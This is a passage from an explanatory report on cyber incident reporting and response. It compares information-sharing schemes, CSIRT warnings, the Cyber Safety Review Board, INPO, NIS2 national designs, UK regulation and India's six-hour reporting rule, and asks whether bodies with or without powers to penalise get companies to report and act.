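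Reporting did not collapse, and by 1997 it was about six times higher than in 1979. This suggests that people will report without complete immunity, at least when they trust the recipient to keep their names secret. The totals cannot fully confirm this because, as Eisenbraun pointed out, each crew member now needed to file separately to get protection, so the total could have held up even if people were reporting fewer incidents. Reynard thought a system could conceivably succeed without the waiver but considered the ban on using reports essential.

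Bond's complaint about the blank forms also shows how enforcement can encourage reports to a separate body. A pilot risks little by reporting a mistake to NASA, since the FAA cannot use the report, and gains protection if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else. That protection matters more when the FAA is likely to find out, so pilots have more reason to report when the FAA is vigilant. If the FAA had stopped punishing anyone, pilots would have lost this reason to report, but they would still have wanted to make flying safer.

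The evidence is stronger for pilots than for companies. A pilot reports alone, risks losing their own licence and can remain anonymous among thousands of others. A water company's report may need approval from managers and lawyers, and the details may identify the company even if it isn't named.

### What is known about cyber incidents

Researchers have much weaker evidence on cyber incidents, partly because a break-in that a company hides leaves no public record. A survey can ask companies about incidents they kept quiet, but those with the most to hide may not answer. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, investigated unreported data breach notifications, whose number can only be estimated from known breaches.

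California was the first American state to require companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. Companies must also tell the authorities if the breach affects more than 500 records. Laube and Böhme write that companies reported many breaches under the law, and they attribute this to how rarely victims could win compensation. On that reading, companies reported because it exposed them to little liability. But the law also required them to report, so the number of reports doesn't show how they would have responded to the same duty with heavier liability.

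A fall in market value may cost a company more than fines and lawsuits. Laube and Böhme cite research finding that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their stock market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $21 million, which is more than the total cost of concealment in the starting case above. Promising not to fine such a company would do little to encourage reporting if its report became public. Promising to keep the report confidential could matter more, and an enforcer could make that promise too.

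European data protection law requires companies to secure personal data and report breaches. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) explains that companies must notify the competent authority, and also the people affected if the risk to them is high. The same authority can fine companies for poor security, which is close to the arrangement that critics of enforcement fear will discourage reporting. But comparing the number of notifications before and after the law took effect could not isolate the effect of possible fines, because the duty to report, the fines and the publicity all began together.

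Nieuwesteeg (2013), in *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, warns against assuming simple cause and effect, and distinguishes a law's effect on the number of notifications from its wider effects. A law can produce more reports without making anyone safer, for example if companies send notices too vague to act on.

Deadlines can distort reports as well. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes why companies might manipulate details of an incident to delay public disclosure. Early disclosure can reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it and alarm customers and investors. If the deadline runs from the day of discovery, a company has a reason to report a later discovery date.

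Voluntary schemes show that removing the threat of penalties is not enough to make companies share. Bouwman (2018), in *Governance of cybersecurity communities*, studied a Dutch government network of about 60 public bodies and operators of vital services. Bouwman interviewed 18 people, including security staff at banks and drinking water companies. Many members used the warnings they received but shared nothing back, and most of the information came from the government bodies that had set up the network. One of these was the Dutch intelligence service, whose involvement may have made some members cautious. But Bouwman's main explanation is that sharing exposes a member to risk while most of the benefit goes to others, as in Laube and Böhme's model.

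In *Cyber Security Information Sharing*, a wider review of sharing schemes for the EU's cyber security agency, De Muynck and Portesi (2015) found similar problems. They call trust a key element but report that most voluntary schemes had no real means of making reluctant members contribute. Members sometimes trusted each other less because those who only took information faced no consequences. Penalising members who contribute nothing could therefore increase trust, even if penalising members for failures they disclose would reduce it. De Muynck and Portesi nevertheless recommended making existing rules more consistent rather than adding new compulsory ones.

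None of this research measures how many more incidents companies would report, or how much more they would admit, if the recipient could not punish them. CIRCIA will not isolate that effect either, because the duty to report and the protection for compulsory reports will start together. Australia's limited-use rule may make the effect easier to isolate, because operators of critical infrastructure already had a duty to report when Parliament adopted the rule.

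Researchers could compare what those operators volunteered before and after November 2024. They would need to allow for changes in the number of attacks and for the other reforms in the same package. They would also need access to the reports, to check whether operators had begun to admit failings such as unread alerts and postponed repairs.

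## What response teams and sharing centres achieve without powers to punish

A CSIRT has to persuade companies to report, and it also has to get other organisations to act on what it learns. Even if the water company reports the flaw in its appliance within hours and the CSIRT sends out a bulletin the same day, the hospital is no safer until someone there installs the patch, and a team without enforcement powers cannot make them do it.

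### How to measure a team's results

The number of reports a team receives is the easiest thing to count but, as with pilots' reports to NASA, it also depends on how many incidents there are. The time between the first report and the first warning is more useful, because an attacker exploiting a new flaw keeps looking for more victims. The team can also check how many of the organisations it warned have fixed the flaw, often by scanning their systems over the internet. The public cares most about repeat incidents, meaning later break-ins through a flaw the team had already warned about, but these take longest to show up and also depend on what attackers choose to do.

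The share of warned organisations that fix a flaw says little about the warning's effect unless it is compared with the share of unwarned organisations that do. Suppose the CSIRT warns 1,000 users of the appliance and 600 install the patch within a month. If 450 of every 1,000 unwarned users also install it that month because they saw the manufacturer's notice, the warning accounts for only about 150 of the 600 installations. To measure this, the CSIRT would have to delay warning some users, which it will be reluctant to do.

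Counts of shared data are even less informative. Much of what sharing centres exchange consists of indicators, technical signs of an attack such as an internet address the attacker used. Computers can exchange millions of them automatically, but an address stops being useful once the attacker switches to another. The water company's one-page account of how the intruder got in could protect more organisations than a million old addresses.

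### Automated Indicator Sharing

The United States has published several years of figures on one such system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA created in 2016 to carry out the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The free, voluntary system passes indicators in real time between federal agencies, companies, sharing centres and foreign partners. CISA cannot penalise participants for what they share or for not sharing.

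The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of CISA's parent department (DHS OIG). The right-hand column also includes defensive measures, such as ways of blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
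| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Between 2020 and 2022, CISA's threat-sharing system lost more than half its participants, and the volume of indicators shared fell by 93%. The inspector general found in 2024 that most of the drop came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators but stopped because of unspecified security concerns about transferring data into the system. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* adds that CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants and stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation found out about the system only through its own research.

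The pause in promotion cannot explain most of the lost participants, because half of them had already left by 2021. None of the causes the inspector general identified involved fear of punishment, so a body that removes that fear completely can still lose members if it neglects them.

The recovery in 2024 is also weak evidence about sharing in general, because it depended heavily on a single cybersecurity company that joined that March. The company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the year's total would have been around 2 million.

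An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that participation in the system rose in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Participants who gave feedback for the inspector general's 2025 report found the system useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 the office approached and may have been the most satisfied.

Official findings about the same years can differ sharply. According to MeriTalk, a joint review by several inspectors general found that sharing improved in 2021 and 2022, when Automated Indicator Sharing collapsed. The review covered several departments and other ways of sharing, so both findings may be right. Neither shows how many attacks the shared information stopped.

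### The 2015 act and its lapses

The 2015 act shields companies from some lawsuits when they share warnings. It also protects them under antitrust law, because regular exchanges between competitors might otherwise count as collusion. A temporary extension keeps the act in force until 11 December.

The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it only through short-term spending bills, and it had lapsed twice by November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

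A long-term renewal has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. Paul wants the bill to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing indicators. One rival bill would have applied the protections retroactively, so that companies that kept sharing during the first lapse would not face lawsuits over it.

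The lapses could have shown how much the protections matter, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The best available evidence is the opinion of Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share.

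Daniel's members had already built their sharing programmes and may have expected Congress to restore the protections, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if the act ended permanently. Still, the alliance kept sharing while the protections were in doubt, and Automated Indicator Sharing shrank even while they were fully in force. At least over a few years, good management seems to matter more to a sharing scheme than legal protection.

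Daniel also said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts to its staff and budget. A company that keeps sharing information may therefore get less back.

### Whether organisations act on warnings

A few researchers have compared organisations that received a warning with others that did not. The best-known comparison followed the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. In April 2014, about three weeks after the flaw became public, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed the people responsible for half the networks and delayed the email to the rest. A little over a week later, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second.

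The warning therefore made recipients almost 50% more likely to patch, a good result for an email from academics most of them had never heard of. But three-fifths of the warned group still had not patched a flaw that had been in the news for a month.

CISA now does something similar for flaws that ransomware gangs often use. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 and found that 852 of the vulnerable devices (49%) were later patched, otherwise protected, or taken offline. Some of those owners would probably have acted anyway, but CISA can't tell how many because it had no comparison group that went unwarned. It also had to infer the changes from later scans, because the people it warns seldom reply.

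*Tell Them They Are a Responsible Entity, Not a Customer* (Ethembabaoglu, Kadenko and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other experiments that help to explain which warnings work. In one, owners of vulnerable systems fixed them faster when researchers warned them directly than when the warnings went through national CSIRTs. In another, detailed abuse reports led to more clean-ups, but the sender's reputation made no difference. Finding the right person to contact was a common problem.

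This casts some doubt on the idea that people act because of a CSIRT's standing. An owner who reads a clear, specific warning may fix the flaw whoever sent it, and sending the warning through a trusted national team may add delay. However, a national CSIRT may know about flaws that outside researchers cannot find by scanning, such as those that companies report in confidence.

### The Dutch warnings that never arrived

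Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, mostly at Delft University of Technology, studied sector CSIRTs, which serve a single sector such as health care. They concentrated on the team for Dutch local governments, which is part of the municipalities' association and has about 19 staff. They presented the study in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

The researchers interviewed 18 people who worked in or with that team, including staff from nine municipalities and the national CSIRT, and then examined the team's records. They later interviewed staff at other sector teams and held a workshop with seven practitioners to see whether the findings applied elsewhere.

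The team's staff regarded warnings about specific vulnerable machines as one of their main services, but the municipalities hardly mentioned them. Some assumed they had received no warnings because they had no problems.

The researchers traced the warnings from their source to find out what had happened. Shadowserver, a non-profit, scans the internet every day and sends lists of vulnerable or compromised machines to national CSIRTs. The Dutch national CSIRT was supposed to forward the relevant entries to the municipal team, whose software would open a ticket and alert the municipality. The researchers matched Shadowserver's lists from 2018 to 2024 against the municipalities' internet addresses, then looked for the corresponding tickets.

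Municipal machines appeared in 67 types of Shadowserver report, but the municipal team had received warnings from only six of them. For those six types, Shadowserver listed at least one municipal machine on 1,365 days, but the team had tickets for only 378 of those days. In 2022, 353 days had a listed machine but no ticket. In 2019, the team received no warnings of this kind.

Staff at the national CSIRT gave several reasons why warnings may not have reached the municipal team. They filtered out some reports to avoid overwhelming recipients, but a municipal team employee who dealt with the warnings did not know about the filter. Emails may have failed, and the software sometimes broke down. Someone may have left the team's address unticked in 2019. The national CSIRT did not routinely check that warnings arrived, and staff said they had wanted to but lacked the resources.

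The address lists were not always current, which could have produced some false matches. To try to prevent this, the researchers discarded any match from before a municipality's latest update or from the same year as that update. This makes it less likely that they exaggerated the failure, and the gap is too large for a few old addresses to explain.

The figure of 378 days out of 1,365, or roughly 27%, measures delivery, not repair. If only 27% of warnings arrived, and each warning that arrived raised the chance of a repair by 13 percentage points, as in the Heartbleed experiment, the service would raise the overall repair rate by about 3.5 points. Fixing delivery could improve security more than any new power over the municipalities.

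But the municipalities contributed to the problem too. The team can pass on a warning only if it knows which addresses belong to whom, and more than 100 of roughly 350 municipalities had last updated their lists in 2014. A municipality with an outdated list gets fewer warnings, and one that gets none sees no reason to update its list. Ethembabaoglu and colleagues note that sector CSIRTs can offer "carrots" to break this cycle but cannot punish anyone. They suggest that the EU's newer cybersecurity rules, which make organisations report incidents, may help, although some organisations lack the staff to do more.

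In the interviews, CSIRT staff also said that organisations under attack do not always invite the team to the first crisis meeting, partly because they fear that it will blame them for poor security. Organisations evidently fear blame even from a team that cannot fine them. The staff worried about seeming too bossy, yet some municipalities wanted the team to be firmer with those that neglected basic security.

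Several municipal security officers valued the CSIRT's general advisories because they helped persuade managers. The officers already knew about the flaws, but their managers did not always believe them. A team with no legal authority can therefore help someone inside the organisation who has authority, or at least access to those who do, but only where a security officer is already pushing for the repair.

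### What the Cyber Safety Review Board could learn

Warnings usually concern a known flaw, but working out why a major break-in happened requires much more from the company involved. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to review cyber incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Its members were government officials and private security experts who all had other full-time jobs. The board could not demand documents or punish anyone.

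Its third investigation was into Microsoft. In May and June 2023, attackers linked to China got into email accounts that the company hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the attackers broke in. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the forged tokens open business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using an activity log that Microsoft provided only to customers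 who paid for a premium service.

The board interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. The board found that the break-in was preventable, that other cloud companies had safeguards Microsoft lacked, and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for basic activity logs. An investigator without subpoena power can therefore get detailed evidence from a company and still criticise it severely in public.

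According to the review, Microsoft tested 46 hypotheses but never worked out how the attackers had stolen the key. A subpoena could not have produced an answer that Microsoft did not have, although it might have let the board search for one itself.

In the other episode, Microsoft said in a September 2023 blog post that it had found the probable cause. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. The board completed its report eight days later. For four months, customers had an explanation that both Microsoft and the board knew was wrong. The power to order a correction, unlike the power to demand documents, might have changed that.

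Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate and respond, because the federal government is a major customer and some of the most senior victims were federal officials. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the board's report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. A smaller company with no government contracts might have declined to answer the board's questions and faced no consequences.

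### The argument over a subpoena

The Cyber Safety Review Board's leaders wanted more than voluntary help. They backed a proposal to establish the board in law and let it issue subpoenas, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps* (Friedman, 2023).

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records the debate at a hearing held two months before the Microsoft report. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, argued that the board should get subpoena power only if it became an independent agency with full-time investigators. Otherwise, Wheeler said, members who worked for technology companies could use the power against competitors, and officials on the board could use it to regulate indirectly. Wheeler compared the arrangement to letting the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline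 executive investigate plane crashes.

John Miller, of a trade association representing 80 technology companies, wanted Congress to bar regulators and litigants from using anything the board obtained, whether or not a company had volunteered it. His proposal is compatible with Wheeler's, because an independent board could compel evidence for its own investigation and Miller's restriction would keep that evidence out of penalty cases.

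CyberScoop reported that when Wheeler tried to investigate incidents for companies, their legal departments said "shut up" because they feared the consequences. An outside board that relies on volunteered evidence has to overcome the same resistance from company lawyers.

Congress did not pass the proposal, and the board's dependence on the executive branch mattered more than its lack of subpoena power. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a "misuse of resources". According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), this removed the board's non-government members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several telephone companies. The Republican chair of the House homeland security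 committee said the new administration should decide whether to appoint new members or replace the board.

A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a successor board to investigate attacks carried out by AI agents. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-person board whose members would each serve five years, after the president had chosen them and the Senate had approved the choice. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, and it would have its own engineers and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault and would work separately from regulators.

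The bill would give the board a legal basis and let it compel evidence, but not punish anyone. The board's main limit would be its scope. It would review attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so an agent's break-in at an ordinary software company might not qualify.

### INPO and the regulator behind it

The American nuclear industry has gone further than most in policing itself. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators realised in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not do so. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

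The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It circulates lessons from incidents, as an information-sharing centre does, but it also checks whether plants have applied them. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and questioning managers. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, and the industry's chief executives learn the results at a private meeting. It does not publish its reports, and it cannot fine a company or close a plant.

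The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside organisations that can penalise nuclear operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or shut down its reactor, and the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The companies also have a strong interest in one another's safety, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

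At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure and a regulator's powers worked together. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then complained to the company's board that its managers had still not dealt with the underlying problems, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

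American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island, but the commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's peer reviews also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant, as did the commission. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

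A national CSIRT could not easily copy this model. INPO deals with a few dozen companies that run similar machines, and it can send engineers to all of them. The Dutch municipal team has 19 people for about 350 municipalities, and a national CSIRT may serve thousands of organisations that have little in common.

### Where trust was enough

Teams without powers to punish have done best when they told willing people something they did not know. The Heartbleed emails led the owners of thousands of servers to patch sooner, and the municipal advisories helped security officers who already wanted to act. Microsoft answered an investigator that could not compel it to, with its reputation and government business at stake.

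Bodies without powers to punish have done worse with organisations that see no benefit in acting. Goodwill did not get the Dutch municipalities to update their address lists, and INPO's criticism alone did not change Peach Bottom. In those cases someone else had to apply pressure, or still has to. A regulator can do this with a fine, but an insurer can also raise a premium, a large customer can threaten to leave, and a legislature can require an organisation to register its systems with the CSIRT.

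The water company's unread alerts are an example of the second kind. Other companies might install a patch after reading a bulletin about the appliance, since that takes an afternoon. Reading every alert means hiring analysts and paying them every year. A CSIRT can recommend hiring them, but a company that has not had a break-in may decide to save the money.

Some of the worst failures were the response bodies' own mistakes, which the power to fine companies would not have corrected. CISA let Automated Indicator Sharing decline without trying to recruit new members, and the Dutch national CSIRT did not check whether its warnings arrived.

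## How national cyber agencies fare when they both assist and penalise

A response team that can only advise has trouble with organisations that ignore it. Several governments have placed their national CSIRT in an agency that can also inspect and fine companies, while others keep the two jobs apart. European countries have taken both approaches under the same EU law, so they are a natural starting point for comparison.

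### What NIS2 allows

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for companies in 18 sectors, including energy, water and health. Governments had to write it into national law by October 2024, and many were late. The directive requires every member state to have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and a regulator, and expressly allows the CSIRT to be part of the regulator.

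A company must report a significant incident to the CSIRT or, where national law requires it, to the regulator. A regulator that receives a report must forward it to the CSIRT at once. The directive's article on reporting does not require the CSIRT to forward every report to the regulator, although the two must cooperate if they are separate bodies.

The water company would have 24 hours from learning of the break-in to send an early warning, saying whether it suspects a crime and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the company would have to add a first assessment of the damage and any technical signs of the attack. A final report, including the likely root cause, would be due a month after that. The body that receives the early warning should reply within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks for it.

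An incident counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, so the company would have to report an intruder who was close to the pumps but had not touched them. If a firewall had blocked the attacker, reporting the near miss would be voluntary.

Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability, but the company remains liable for any poor security that the report reveals. The directive also lists a significant incident as a possible reason for a special audit, so an honest report can lead to one. Unlike the American reporting act, NIS2 has no general restriction on how reported information can be used.

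The directive's preamble, which is not binding, acknowledges that this may be a problem. It says only that where a CSIRT is part of a regulator, countries should be able to consider "functional separation" between helping companies and supervising them, to strengthen trust.

### Six national designs

The table shows how six countries divide the work. The French row is based on the bill the Senate passed in March 2025, and the Dutch row on the bill the government sent to parliament in June 2025.

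| Country and cyber agency | Who receives reports | Who inspects | Who fines | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (BSI) | BSI, through an office shared with the civil protection agency | BSI, with the network regulator in energy and telecoms | The same bodies | The response team is its own unit within BSI |
| France (ANSSI) | ANSSI | ANSSI | An independent sanctions commission | ANSSI brings the case and others decide it |
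| Italy (ACN) | The national CSIRT, inside ACN | ACN, with support from ministries | ACN | Different departments respond and supervise |
| Belgium (CCB) | CCB | CCB's inspection service and sector authorities | CCB or a sector authority | The inspection service is distinct from the response team |
| Netherlands (NCSC) | The CSIRT and the sector regulator, through one portal | Sector regulators | Sector regulators | Separate organisations |
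| United Kingdom (NCSC) | Sector regulators, with NCSC to be added by a pending bill | Sector regulators | Sector regulators | Separate organisations |

Germany, Italy and Belgium come closest to having a single agency that does everything. For the most serious category of company, NIS2 requires their maximum fine to be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In France, ANSSI's staff would help a company, inspect it and prepare the case against it, but a separate commission that includes senior judges would decide on the fine. This addresses the worry that an agency will judge its own earlier advice too kindly. It does less to reassure a company deciding what to admit, because the staff who hear the admission can still use it to build a case. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has tried to calm such fears by promising companies about three years to adapt before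 the agency seeks penalties.

The Netherlands assigns assistance and enforcement to different organisations, but both receive the same incident report. A Dutch water company might therefore have as much reason as a German one to be cautious about reporting.

Germany gives companies stronger protection in a related field. Under its data protection act, authorities may use a company's notice of a personal data breach in a fine case against that company only if the company agrees. The same authority receives the notice and can impose the fine. A single body can therefore hold both roles if the law restricts how it uses the notices, although it still has to find its evidence elsewhere.

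### What the combined agencies have achieved

Operators of critical infrastructure in Germany have had to report serious incidents to BSI, the national cyber agency, since the mid-2010s. BSI could already fine them before 2021, when Germany raised the maximum fine from €100,000 to as much as €20 million. Operators filed more than 700 reports in the year to June 2024, up from about 490 the year before.

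Operators evidently kept reporting incidents to an agency that could impose large fines. But attacks were becoming more common, the law had come to cover more operators, and the reports included technical failures as well as attacks. Nobody knows how many reports an agency without the power to fine would have received.

Italy's count of cyber incidents was rising before most companies had to report them under NIS2. ACN counted 573 incidents with a confirmed impact in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, and most companies' duty to report began only in January 2026. If the count rises again in 2026, some of the increase would probably have happened without the new duty.

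The combined agencies also struggle with scale. *Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (Kamara and van den Boom, 2022), a study of six European teams for the Dutch cyber centre, found that most expected to serve many more organisations. Some lacked the money to expand or could not find people with the right skills. Germany's NIS2 law, in force since December 2025, raised the number of companies BSI supervises from about 4,500 to about 29,500.

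An agency that both assists and penalises companies has to choose between sending an expert to help one under attack and sending the same expert to inspect another. Belgium has shifted some of the inspection work to approved private auditors, whose certificates companies can use to prove their security. Kamara and van den Boom likewise suggest that certified private firms could help CSIRTs reach companies in newly covered sectors. An agency could use either approach whether or not it has the power to fine.

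### Britain's cyber centre and its regulators

Britain separated assistance from enforcement in 2018. Its Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations name GCHQ as the national computer security incident response team, a job done by GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Sector regulators enforce the rules, with the Information Commissioner's Office covering online services such as cloud computing. Fines can reach £17 million.

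The law firm Linklaters writes that the government deliberately kept the NCSC from becoming a regulator so that it could be a "friend" to companies in a crisis. Linklaters used freedom-of-information requests to examine what the regulators did between 2021 and 2024, and found no meaningful enforcement. An earlier official review had similar findings. A lawyer quoted by Computer Weekly noted that regulators had levied no fines and received fewer reports than the government had expected.

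Linklaters suggests that spreading the work across many regulators may be partly to blame, because each has other urgent priorities and may lack the confidence to judge a technical subject. This is a drawback of Britain's design, and it supports the argument that a state will struggle to find enough experts for both an agency that assists and one that enforces.

Linklaters nevertheless asks whether weak enforcement might be a good thing. In its experience, an investigation during a live incident takes staff away from the repair and makes them less frank with the regulator. The firm advises companies in such investigations, so it has seen this first-hand, but it also has clients who would prefer fewer investigations. It gives no measure of how much franker companies became when regulators did not fine them.

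The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* concluded that the rules were largely achieving their aims and recommended keeping them.

### Thirty reports and 89 serious incidents

Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, found that regulators received reports of 103 incidents in 2024, of which only 30 were cybersecurity incidents. The energy department received no reports. In the year to August 2024, meanwhile, the NCSC dealt with 89 incidents that it ranked as significant or highly significant.

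The two counts are not directly comparable, because the NCSC helps organisations in every part of the economy, including many that the NIS Regulations do not cover, and the counts cover different 12-month periods. They therefore do not show that companies told the NCSC about incidents while hiding them from the regulators. The researchers, whose work the NCSC funded, argue only that the regulations are a limited way of collecting reports.

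The legal threshold for reporting probably explains much of the low number of recorded incidents. Operators of essential services have to report an incident only if it significantly affects the continuity of the service. An intruder could steal passwords from a water company's network for weeks without triggering this duty. The Record found that many organisations had tried to report incidents that regulators did not count because they fell below the threshold. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recorded only one report above the threshold between 2021 and 2023.

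Some of Ali and Hicks's figures suggest that organisations were not afraid to report to regulators that could fine them, because they reported more than the law required. The health department in England received 54 reports in 2024, and only six met the threshold for mandatory reporting. Three of the four digital infrastructure reports that Ofcom received were voluntary. The drinking water inspectorate received five reports of cybersecurity incidents below the threshold and three above it.

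British companies had little reason to worry about reporting to regulators that could fine them, because the regulators hardly ever used that power. In Scotland, 11 of 20 reports to the government in 2024 missed the 72-hour deadline. The companies' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a regulator that regularly issued fines.

### A discount for calling the helper

The exception is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has fined companies for poor security under data protection law, including three fines totalling about £4.5 million between 2021 and 2024, according to Linklaters. A company that had lost customers' data therefore had reason to fear that anything it told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) might reach the ICO.

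In 2023 the NCSC and the ICO signed a memorandum to reassure such companies. The NCSC promised not to give the ICO information from a company it was helping unless the company consented, as Inside Privacy reported. According to The Record, the NCSC said that passing it on would be illegal under the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

The ICO also agreed to look for ways to show that working with the NCSC would reduce a company's penalty. It has since cited such cooperation, along with other steps such as helping those affected, as a reason for reducing two fines. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, which supplies software to the health service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack, about half what it had first proposed. That October it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, down from a proposed £45 million.

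Economists' models of self-reporting support a discount of this kind. It works only because the ICO can impose the original fine, and it does not require the ICO and the NCSC to merge. However, a company cannot tell in advance how much it will save by cooperating, because the ICO does not state how much each reason reduces the fine. The memorandum also covers only the ICO, while the NIS Regulations require the national CSIRT to cooperate with the other enforcers so that they can do their jobs.

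### The British bill

Keeping the two roles apart has delayed the NCSC. Under the 2018 rules, a company has 72 hours to tell its regulator, which then tells the NCSC. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) says this delays help. If the water company took the full 72 hours, the NCSC might hear about the flawed appliance on the fourth day, three days after it could have started warning hospitals.

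The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies to report an incident in a short notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, sending each to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time. The short notice needs only the company's name, the affected service and brief details. Companies would also have to report a break-in that is likely to have a significant impact, even if it has not yet disrupted anything. As introduced, the bill would raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

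The NCSC would still have no power to fine, and companies could ask it for help in confidence. But under the bill as introduced, they would also have to send it the fuller report, which their regulator would receive too, including anything it reveals about unread alerts.

The bill was close to becoming law in late 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government tabled an amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

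New duties may not change much if the regulators remain short of staff. In November, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules, Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

### India's six-hour rule

India has gone furthest in giving a response team legal powers. CERT-In, part of the electronics and IT ministry, can demand information from any company and issue binding directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Anyone who refuses can face up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine a hundredfold in 2023, to 10 million rupees (about $120,000). Only a court can impose these penalties, after a complaint from one of CERT-In's authorised officers.

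In April 2022 CERT-In used this power to order companies to report incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. Companies already had to report serious incidents, but without such a precise deadline. The order lists 20 types of event, including attacks on AI systems and the probing of critical networks. It also tells companies to keep system logs for 180 days and give them to CERT-In on request.

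CERT-In, India's national cyber agency, told companies to report incidents within six hours of noticing them. By then, a water company might know only that someone had logged in at 3 a.m. with an administrator's password. Eleven industry groups, mostly from the United States and Europe, asked for 72 hours. They argued that early reports would be unreliable and that reporting every probe would make serious cases harder to spot. CERT-In kept the deadline but gave smaller companies until September to comply.

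Another part of the order did drive companies away. It required providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, to keep customers' names and addresses for at least five years, and ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India. They objected to surveillance of their customers rather than to reporting incidents, but their departure shows one risk of giving a single body broad legal powers. CERT-In could issue both demands in the same document, and distrust of one could easily spread to the other.

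The government has given Parliament these annual totals of incidents that CERT-In received or tracked:

| Year | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 394,499 |
| 2020 | 1,158,208 |
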